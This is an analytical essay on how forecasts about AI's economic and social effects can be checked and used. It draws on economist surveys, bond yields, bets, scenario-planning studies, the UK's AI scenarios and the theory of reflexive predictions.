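The survey by Karger and colleagues works like a tree with a single fork. The fork is whether AI progress turns out to be rapid by the end of 2030, and it is less informative about employment than one might expect. If progress is rapid, the median economist's forecast for labour force participation in 2050 falls from 58.3% to 55%. Experts disagree mainly about what capable AI does to an economy, so a better fork would be what happened to jobs in industries that had already adopted it.

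The participation rate in January 2030 would also do little to distinguish the rapid-progress forecast from the overall one. The economists' combined 80% range for that month is 53.1% to 64.4% under rapid progress and 56.9% to 65.2% overall, so any rate between 56.9% and 64.4% fits both.

### 55% or 8%?

Under rapid progress, the survey's median figure for 2050 was 54% among AI experts, 54.6% among superforecasters and 57.7% among the public, all close to the economists' 55%. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, 8% of Americans have paid work in the mid-2030s. This gap is a disagreement only if the survey and Plan A figures measure the same thing, which is worth checking.

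| | Survey of economists | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | 55% | 8% |
| Condition | AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. | The US and China sign a deal in 2029 and hold AI at the level of top experts. |
| Date | January 2050 | Mid-2030s |
| Measure | People aged 16 and over who work or are looking for work | Americans in paid work |

The difference in measures is easy to correct. The median economist expects jobseekers to make up about 6% of the labour force in 2050 under rapid progress, so if 55% of people are in the labour force, roughly 0.94 × 55% ≈ 52% would be working. Correcting for the date widens the gap, because a straight line between the economists' figures for 2030 and 2050 passes through about 58% in 2036.

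The conditions are harder to compare. Plan A includes a citizen's dividend that people could live on, so some of those who no longer work may have chosen to quit. The survey's rapid scenario includes no such payment. But it asked economists to imagine machines that surpass people at most tasks by 2030, several years before AI in Plan A reaches the level of top experts. It also gave employers two more decades to replace people.

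The figures conflict, and the main reason seems to be that they are based on different assumptions about how quickly employers would use machines that can already do the work. Economists explaining why powerful AI would bring only modest growth most often cited slow adoption, as with electricity. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, imagines a workforce of AIs that doubles once or twice a year.

The economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average, and Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A gives itself, or something like it, a 5–20% chance. Most likely, nobody will ever score either estimate.

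Economic growth is a more promising source of evidence. In Plan A, GDP grows by about 85% in 2032–33. Under rapid progress, the median economist gives only a 10% chance that US growth will average more than 7% a year even in the late 2040s. Because both sides have given numbers, we know roughly how likely each considers several years of growth above 7%, so such growth would be evidence about at least the output part of the dispute. People would also see it well before employment approached 8%.

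Other social forecasts in Plan A have no early sign this good. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that by 2037 political factions would be "totally destroyed and rebuilt" around issues that few people argue about now. A party splitting over AI in 2028 would be little evidence for his forecast, because parties also split over many issues in ordinary politics.

### What bond prices can and can't reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if bond traders, who risk money on the distant future, expected transformative AI soon, real (after-inflation) interest rates would already be high. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow against their future income, while people who expect it to kill everyone have no reason to save. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract lenders.

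Economists often write the relation for growth as

*r* = *ρ* + *θ* × *g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience and *g* is the expected growth of consumption. *θ* measures how much people dislike having far more to spend at one time than at another. If *θ* is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich.

Suppose *ρ* is 1% and *θ* is 1. Ordinary growth of 2% a year then gives a rate of 3%. If traders were sure that AI would raise growth to 20% after ten years, growth over the next thirty years would average 14%, and the thirty-year rate should be about 15%.

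Actual rates have been far lower. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives a 30-year real rate of 1.6% on 10 May 2023 and treats such low rates as evidence against AGI within twenty years. It relies more on the one-year rate, then 1.2%, but that rate mostly reflects what people expect over the next year. The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds was around 2.5% for much of 2025. The US Treasury publishes this yield every working day, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

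These yields are also below the 3% that the formula gives for ordinary growth. With these values, the formula's estimate is too high even if AI never matters, so changes in yields are probably a better guide than their level.

Chow and colleagues conclude that either transformative AI is a long way off or markets are radically underestimating how soon it will come. There is a milder possibility, which is that traders take it seriously but think it unlikely. A bond that pays $1 in thirty years is worth about 41 cents today at a rate of 3%, and 1.5 cents at 15%. If traders give the boom a 10% chance, the bond is worth

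0.9 × 41.2 + 0.1 × 1.5 ≈ 37.2 cents

That corresponds to a yield of about 3.3%, only a third of a percentage point higher than without the boom. Even a 50% chance would raise the yield only to about 5.3%. So low yields are good evidence that traders don't think explosive growth is nearly certain, but weak evidence that they put its chance below 10%. Yields have risen by more than a third of a point since 2023, but heavier government borrowing could also explain the rise.

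A 10% chance of extinction within thirty years would raise real interest rates almost as much as a 10% chance of the boom, because the bond would be worth nothing to anyone after extinction. This severely limits what we can learn from the test about life after superintelligence. If real rates jumped to 8%, we might infer that traders expected something enormous, but not whether they expected the boom or extinction.

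Some economists doubt that rates would rise at all. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The formula assumes that an extra dollar matters less as people get richer. That is reasonable if AI brings more of the same goods, but if it brings an extra fifty years of healthy life, people may want to save now to afford them.

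Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has a more damaging result. In his model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. The formula above would give a rate of 12%. This could happen, for example, if some people expect their own incomes to fall while average income grows. A bookkeeper who expects cheap AI to cap her wage might expect to consume 5% less each year. For her, the formula gives 1% − 5% = −4%, so she would accept a loss on a safe bond to have something left later. If many people are in her position, their savings push yields down.

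If Maresca is right, low yields fit both a world where AI fizzles out and a world where it takes most jobs. Shares might then be more informative, because in his model the extra return investors get for holding them grows from 6% to over 20%. But *Transformative AGI by 2043* points out that share prices are harder to interpret, since AI could make one company's products more valuable and drive another out of business.

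### Questions that may never resolve

Collecting statistics forever would not settle some claims. For example, the claim that people in 2080 are better off than they would have been without superintelligence compares the real 2080 with one that never happened. Policy questions have the same problem, because nobody can observe the same country both with and without a basic income at the same time.

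In 2021 Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring for questions whose answers can't yet be checked. Two groups of skilled forecasters answer the same question separately, and each person's score depends on how close they come to the other group's median. If you believe the other group is working hard to get the answer right, the best way to predict their answer is to work hard on it yourself. When the researchers tried the method on questions that did resolve, forecasters scored this way were about as accurate as forecasters rewarded for being right.

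But reciprocal scoring rewards agreement, so a mistake that everyone shares goes unpenalized. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 would have scored very well against another group like themselves. Someone who had said 80% would have been much closer to the truth but received a penalty of about (0.8 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.60. The method gives people a reason to think carefully about the later society, but it adds no evidence about what that society will be like.

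Bets avoid this problem because they depend on what happens, but the winner must be able to collect and still care about the money. In 2017 Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless unaligned AI has ended the world by the start of 2030. Because Caplan paid first, Yudkowsky doesn't have to collect after winning, when he expects to be dead. But this also turns the bet into a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone sure the world would end should accept those terms, but someone who just needed $100 might accept them too.

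A bet on abundance can understate a person's confidence in it, because the winnings would come when money is worth less to her. Suppose a woman gives an 80% chance that AI will make everyone a hundred times richer by 2045. If *θ* is 1, a dollar in that boom will be worth a hundredth of what it is worth to her now. A sceptic offers her a bet in which she pays $1 if the boom doesn't come and wins a larger sum if it does. Winning $25 in the boom would be worth as much to her as winning 25 cents today, and 0.8 × $0.25 = 0.2 × $1, so she needs at least $25 for every dollar she risks. An onlooker who knew only that she had refused odds of 20 to 1 would conclude that she gave the boom less than a 5% chance.

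Prediction markets have these problems and others. Sarma and colleagues note that a rich participant can easily manipulate prices on questions about the distant future, where few people trade, and that people with a stake in AI companies may want to influence what others believe about AI. Traders could settle in land or some other asset that stays scarce, which would help if money lost its value but not if the courts that enforce ownership were gone.

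In the table below, the claims are invented, and "afterwards" means after the change that the claim describes.

| Claim | When can people test it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopt AI hire fewer young workers than similar firms that don't. | Now | Researchers can match payroll records to AI use. |
| Real 30-year bond yields rise in the week after a major AI release. | Now | Yields and release dates are public. |
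| US growth averages more than 7% a year from 2028 to 2032. | Now, as each year's figures come out | A few slow years would make the average very hard to reach. |
| Five years after AI matches top experts at lower cost, fewer than 30% of American adults have paid jobs. | Only afterwards | The condition has to come true first. |
| In 2060, Americans divide politically over issues that hardly anyone argues about today. | Only afterwards | Pollsters could compare old and new surveys, but no present sign has a known likelihood. |
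| Humans survive the first century after superintelligence. | Only afterwards, and only if it is true | If it is false, nobody will be there to record it. |
| People in 2080 are better off than they would have been without superintelligence. | Never | Nobody can observe the other 2080. |
| Work will eventually become optional. | Never, as worded | "Eventually" sets no date by which the claim could fail. |

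## Whether a fallible forecast improves decisions

A parliament that votes in 2027 has to use the forecasts it has, because it can't wait until 2050 to learn which were accurate. A forecast that is often wrong may still be better than none.

### What an imperfect forecast is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will cause mass job losses. If the losses come and the government hasn't prepared, they will do $50 billion of damage. Preparing costs $10 billion whether or not the losses come, and for simplicity we assume it prevents all of the damage. The expected cost of doing nothing is 0.3 × $50 billion = $15 billion, which is more than the cost of preparing, so the government prepares.

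Now a panel of forecasters offers to predict whether the losses will come. It is right 80% of the time, both when losses are coming and when they aren't. The chance that it predicts losses is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, and the government then prepares. Otherwise the government saves its money. It suffers the damage only if losses come after the panel has ruled them out, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The expected cost is

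0.38 × 10 + 0.06 × 50 = 6.8

So the panel is worth 3.2 to the government, although it is wrong one time in five.

A panel that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing to the government. When the panel predicts no losses, the government's estimate of the probability of losses falls, by Bayes' rule, from 30% only to 0.12/0.54, or about 22%. Doing nothing would then cost about 0.22 × 50 = 11 on average, more than the 10 it costs to prepare, so the government should prepare whatever the panel predicts. Following the panel's predictions would raise its expected cost to 0.46 × 10 + 0.12 × 50 = 10.6.

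| How often the panel is right | Expected cost if the government uses it well | Value of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 0 |
| 70% | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| 100% | 3 | 7 |

A forecast is worth the amount by which it lowers the expected cost of the best choice, and it lowers that cost only if some possible result would change the choice. Here the government should prepare whenever its estimate is above 10/50 = 20%, so a forecast helps only if it could move the estimate across 20%. A panel must be right more than about 63% of the time to do that.

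The 80% panel can change a government's choice only if the government's own estimate starts between about 6% and 50%. Whatever the panel predicted, a government that starts at 60% would prepare and one that starts at 3% would do nothing. People who are very sure about AI, in either direction, therefore have little to gain from another forecast of moderate quality, provided their confidence is justified.

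The weak point is the panel's 80% accuracy, which nobody can measure for forecasts about society after superintelligence, but a government doesn't need to know the figure exactly. If it thinks the panel is equally likely to be right 80% or 60% of the time, it can treat the panel as right 70% of the time, which is still worth 1.3.

A detailed scenario can help even if it predicts nothing. Suppose that writing one reveals a way to prepare that costs 6 instead of 10. The government saves 4, more than the 80% panel saved it, even though its estimate of job losses does not change. The AI Futures Project reports that writing its own drafts helped in this way, by showing that the technology for checking a treaty was missing.

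### What scenarios do to the people who use them

A vivid story may also distort the estimate. Philip Tetlock asked political experts to imagine many possible futures for the Japanese economy and for Canada, including ways Canada might break up. Bryan Caplan summarises the results in *Mind Wide Open*. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada's futures added up to 158%, although only one of those futures could happen. The experts had also raised their estimates for events that never happened, so their accuracy fell.

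Tetlock generally finds that open-minded "foxes" forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on a theory. But in this exercise, the foxes who specialised in the subject made the worst errors. Dismissing the odder stories protected the hedgehogs.

An error of that size could easily change the government's choice. If its estimate of mass job losses would be 15% without the error, doing nothing is cheaper, because the expected loss is 7.5 and acting costs 10. An error in the same proportion raises the estimate to about 24%, and the government spends the 10 anyway. Experts who consider a full set of futures can catch the mistake by checking that their probabilities add up to 100%, but someone who has read only one gripping scenario can't make that check.

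People tend to find a detailed story more likely than a bare claim it contains, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Paul Schoemaker, who studies business strategy, thinks this weakness can be useful because people are also overconfident, so the ranges they give for uncertain quantities are too narrow. If stories make unusual outcomes feel more likely, people may widen their ranges, and one bias will partly cancel the other.

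In Schoemaker's 1993 experiments, MBA students widened their ranges for figures such as profit margins and market share. But Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, point out that another experiment found the reverse. In 1996, Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates to forecast things like the world's population and Chicago's murder rate five decades ahead. Students who had used scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Schoemaker's study had no control group, and his students knew more about their subject, so either difference might explain the conflict. We can't yet tell whether the undergraduates' extra confidence was justified, because their forecasts can't be checked until the 2040s.

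To get evidence from people making real decisions, Phadnis and colleagues ran day-long workshops for American transport agencies that had to choose investments, such as highways and ports, for the next 30 years. The participants included company owners, government planners and academics. Each first said whether the agency should make each investment, and how sure they were. The researchers then divided them at random among three or four scenarios, keeping a similar mix of organisations in each group. Participants spent the morning on their own scenario and the afternoon comparing all of them, then answered the same questions again.

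Experts at a state transport department changed 189 of 343 judgments after a workshop, counting changes in either the recommendation or their confidence in it. Their recommendations against an investment rose from 69 to 94. At an ocean port, 198 of 285 judgments changed. Overall confidence hardly changed. The state experts called themselves highly certain 158 times before the workshop and 157 times after it, and average confidence at the port went from 0.811 to 0.814.

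Some of those changes would probably have happened without any scenarios, because people don't answer the same question identically a few days apart, and these workshops had no control group either. The port's survey also used a finer scale for confidence, which makes changes easier to detect. The study is informative because of the direction of the changes. After the morning session, experts became more favourable to an investment that had proved useful in their own scenario and less favourable to one that hadn't. Scenarios were assigned at random, so the direction in which many of the experts moved was also a matter of chance. A minister who has read one AI scenario is in the same position as these experts after the morning session.

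After seeing several scenarios, the experts preferred more flexible ways of making some investments. Robust decision-making often leads to flexible choices too. Flexibility is probably wise over 30 years, but the study can't show that the experts' decisions improved because, as Phadnis and colleagues note, too many other things affect how an investment turns out.

The evidence from companies is weaker. Shell became famous for using scenarios after it coped well with the 1973 oil crisis, and by 1981 about 38% of the largest American firms reported using them. One study linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but successful firms may have more time and money for it. Schoemaker, who wrote the three most cited papers on scenario planning, has called the evidence that it is useful "anecdotal".

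### Have official AI scenarios changed anything?

British officials wrote their first set of scenarios, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. They chose five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how much countries cooperate, and gave each one two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They discarded all but 13 as incoherent, and experts voted for the final five.

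The office's replacement, *AI Scenarios 2030*, came out in June 2026. Its five scenarios range from "Slow Burn", in which AI beats humans at only a minority of cognitive tasks, to "Take-Off", in which it beats experts at virtually all of them. Only "Take-Off" comes close to superintelligence, and every scenario stops in 2030, so the set covers the transition and very little of the society that follows.

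The Centre for Future Generations used a similar method. It began with 25 factors, kept 9, and treated each as something that either happens or doesn't, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. It threw out the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy and grouped the rest. The published version, *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each.

Both organisations left out some futures for reasons other than their likelihood. The British officials avoided largely benign scenarios in their first set because they wanted hard problems for policymakers. The Centre left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows, explaining that these were less relevant to policy, though not necessarily unlikely. Both choices make sense for a stress test. But if readers judge how likely misuse is by how often it appears in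 the stories, as Tetlock's experts might have done, they will overestimate it.

Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, writes in her foreword to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) that officials across government have used the first set of scenarios to stress-test policies. She doesn't name a policy that changed as a result. The Centre hoped to influence major decisions, such as where to invest billions, so it chose factors that could alter them. The only influence it documents is that of other scenarios on its own work. It took ideas from Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story about 2026, and felt that the British scenarios confirmed its choice of method.

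This is weak evidence that the scenarios changed nothing, because governments seldom explain why they dropped or rewrote a plan. A department could find out fairly cheaply whether scenarios change decisions by asking officials, as the transport agencies did, to write down their decision before and after the exercise. It could also give a second group the same amount of time to discuss the policy without scenarios.

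A more basic limitation is that the 2026 scenarios deliberately omit probabilities. This does no harm for the few "low regret" measures named in the first British report, such as teaching people to use AI safely, which look sensible in all five futures. Under the rule for valuing forecasts, paying to find out which future is coming before adopting them would be pointless. But the report also lists trade-offs, such as whether to let anyone download and adapt the most powerful models. The best answer to these depends on which future arrives, so officials need at least rough probabilities. Convergence Analysis, a research group that favours scenario planning, draws much the same conclusion and adds that scenarios can help identify which questions are worth forecasting.

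### Forecasts that alter their own outcome

A forecast that changes decisions may also change the thing it forecasts. If a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to that road and fill it up. Such forecasts are reflexive, meaning that publishing them changes the chance of what they predict. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made economic forecasting impossible, because people would react to any forecast with enough authority in ways that altered the result. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes his argument and the reply it received a generation later.

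The reply came in 1954, from Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, who wrote about prices, and from Herbert Simon, who wrote about election polls. Both papers distinguish a private forecast, which nobody hears, from a public one. Let *p* be the published chance of an event and *R*(*p*) the true chance once people have reacted to it. A public forecast is correct if

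*p* = *R*(*p*)

Suppose mass job losses have a 60% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and every 10 percentage points of published risk lead people to take precautions that lower the true risk by 5 points. If the published forecast is *p*, the true risk is then *R*(*p*) = 0.6 − 0.5*p*. A forecast of 0.6 will be wrong, because the true risk falls to 0.3. A forecast of 0.3 will also be wrong, because people take fewer precautions and the true risk is 0.45. But if the forecast is 0.4, the true risk is 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, so the forecast is correct after everyone has read it.

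Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that such a number exists whenever *R* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a jump in the result. A graph of *R* shows why. It is a square with the published chance along the bottom and the true chance up the side, both running from 0 to 1. Along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, the published chance equals the true chance. The curve for *R* starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. Because the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct.

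Grunberg and Modigliani seem too optimistic in concluding that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster has to know *R*, including how far people will believe the forecast. If people in the example react only half as strongly as the forecaster assumed, *R*(*p*) is 0.6 − 0.25*p*. Publishing 0.4 then makes the true chance 0.5, whereas publishing 0.48 would have been correct. Pollsters can learn how voters react over many elections, but superintelligence will arrive only once. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

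### When the government acts above a threshold

People may respond gradually to a forecast, but governments often either pass a law or don't. Suppose the government in the earlier example, which prepares when its estimate is above 20%, takes that estimate straight from the published forecast, and that preparing now lowers the chance of mass job losses from 30% to 5%. If forecasters publish any figure above 20%, the government prepares and the true chance is 5%. If they publish 20% or less, it does nothing and the true chance is 30%. No published figure can therefore be correct. A threshold doesn't always cause this problem. If the government prepared only above 40%, a forecast of 30% would be correct, because the government wouldn't act on it.

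Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters who randomise can still be right on average, even when the response to a forecast jumps. Suppose 100 regional governments face this problem. A forecaster picks 40 at random and tells them that their chance of mass job losses is just over 20%, and tells the other 60 that it is just under. The 40 prepare, and about 2 of them suffer mass job losses. The other 60 don't prepare, and about 18 of them do. In total, about 20 of the 100 regions suffer losses, which matches the forecasts.

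These forecasts are accurate overall but terrible for the regions. Telling all 100 regions that the risk was just over 20% would have greatly overstated it, but only about 5 would have suffered. Perdomo shows more generally that forecasts can match outcomes on average while explaining none of the variation between them. Perdomo's method uses many repeated cases to learn how people react, so it suits schools or hospitals better than a single transition to superintelligence.

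Sometimes more than one forecast would be correct if published. Palacio-Vera calls people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do "hermits", and people who do the same "trackers". Drivers avoiding a jam are hermits, and savers joining a run on a bank are trackers. Two governments that each race to build superintelligence because they expect the other to race would also be trackers. Suppose the chance of a race is 95% if forecasters publish a figure above 50%, and 30% if they publish a lower one. Either 95% or 30% would then be correct if published, so the facts alone don't determine which figure a forecaster should choose.

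Rewarding accuracy would make matters worse. The expected Brier score of a correct forecast *q* is *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.0475 for 95% and 0.21 for 30%. A forecaster rewarded for low scores would therefore do best to forecast 95%, which would make a race likely. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) considers this danger for AI systems that make forecasts. One remedy is to have the system treat people's reaction as fixed while it chooses its forecast, then observe the new reaction and repeat. The system may still settle on 95%, but only because of its starting point, not because a race is easier to predict.

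### *AI 2027* and the British scenarios

According to Axios' *First look*, Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, but that doesn't show that it changed any of his decisions. Even if it did, the public doesn't know in which direction. One reader might conclude from OpenBrain's two-month lead over its Chinese rival that both countries should slow down, and another that America needs a longer lead.

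If leaders slowed AI development because of *AI 2027*, its worst ending would not come true, and the scenario would have done more good than an accurate one. If they sped up, the scenario would have helped bring about what its authors feared. The government in the first example could not be made worse off by consulting a panel, since it could ignore the result. This no longer holds when a rival reads the same forecast and reacts to it. Publishing a scenario can therefore leave everyone worse off, even if each reader responds sensibly.

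Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right policy when the audience probably won't listen. If nobody acts on a public forecast, reflexivity isn't a problem, because the forecast doesn't affect the outcome it predicts, just as if it had been kept private. This makes it the easiest kind of forecast to score, but under the rule for valuing forecasts it has no value, because it doesn't change any decisions.

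Forecasters can avoid the threshold problem by publishing two conditional forecasts, for example a 30% chance of mass job losses if the government doesn't prepare and 5% if it does. Both can be correct however the government reacts, and the government can compare them to see how much preparation would reduce the risk. However, only the forecast whose condition is met can be tested against what happens.

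The British scenarios take half of this approach. They leave out any new UK government policy so that officials can add their own and see what changes. The first report describes it as "implausible" that the government would do nothing before 2030. This is a reasonable way to help someone choose a policy, but it will be hard to tell later whether the scenarios were right, because they assume a condition that almost certainly won't hold.

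A scenario is harder to check against events the more control Britain has over the outcome. British officials can't do much about the pace of AI research in California, so by 2030 people will be able to judge fairly well which of the scenarios' three paths for AI capability came closest. Officials have much more control over welfare and retraining. In "Transformation Economy", AI pushes people out of most tasks and the profits largely go abroad. If Britain adopts a generous policy for displaced workers and the tensions in that scenario never appear, the outcome alone won't show whether the scenario was mistaken or led somebody to act.
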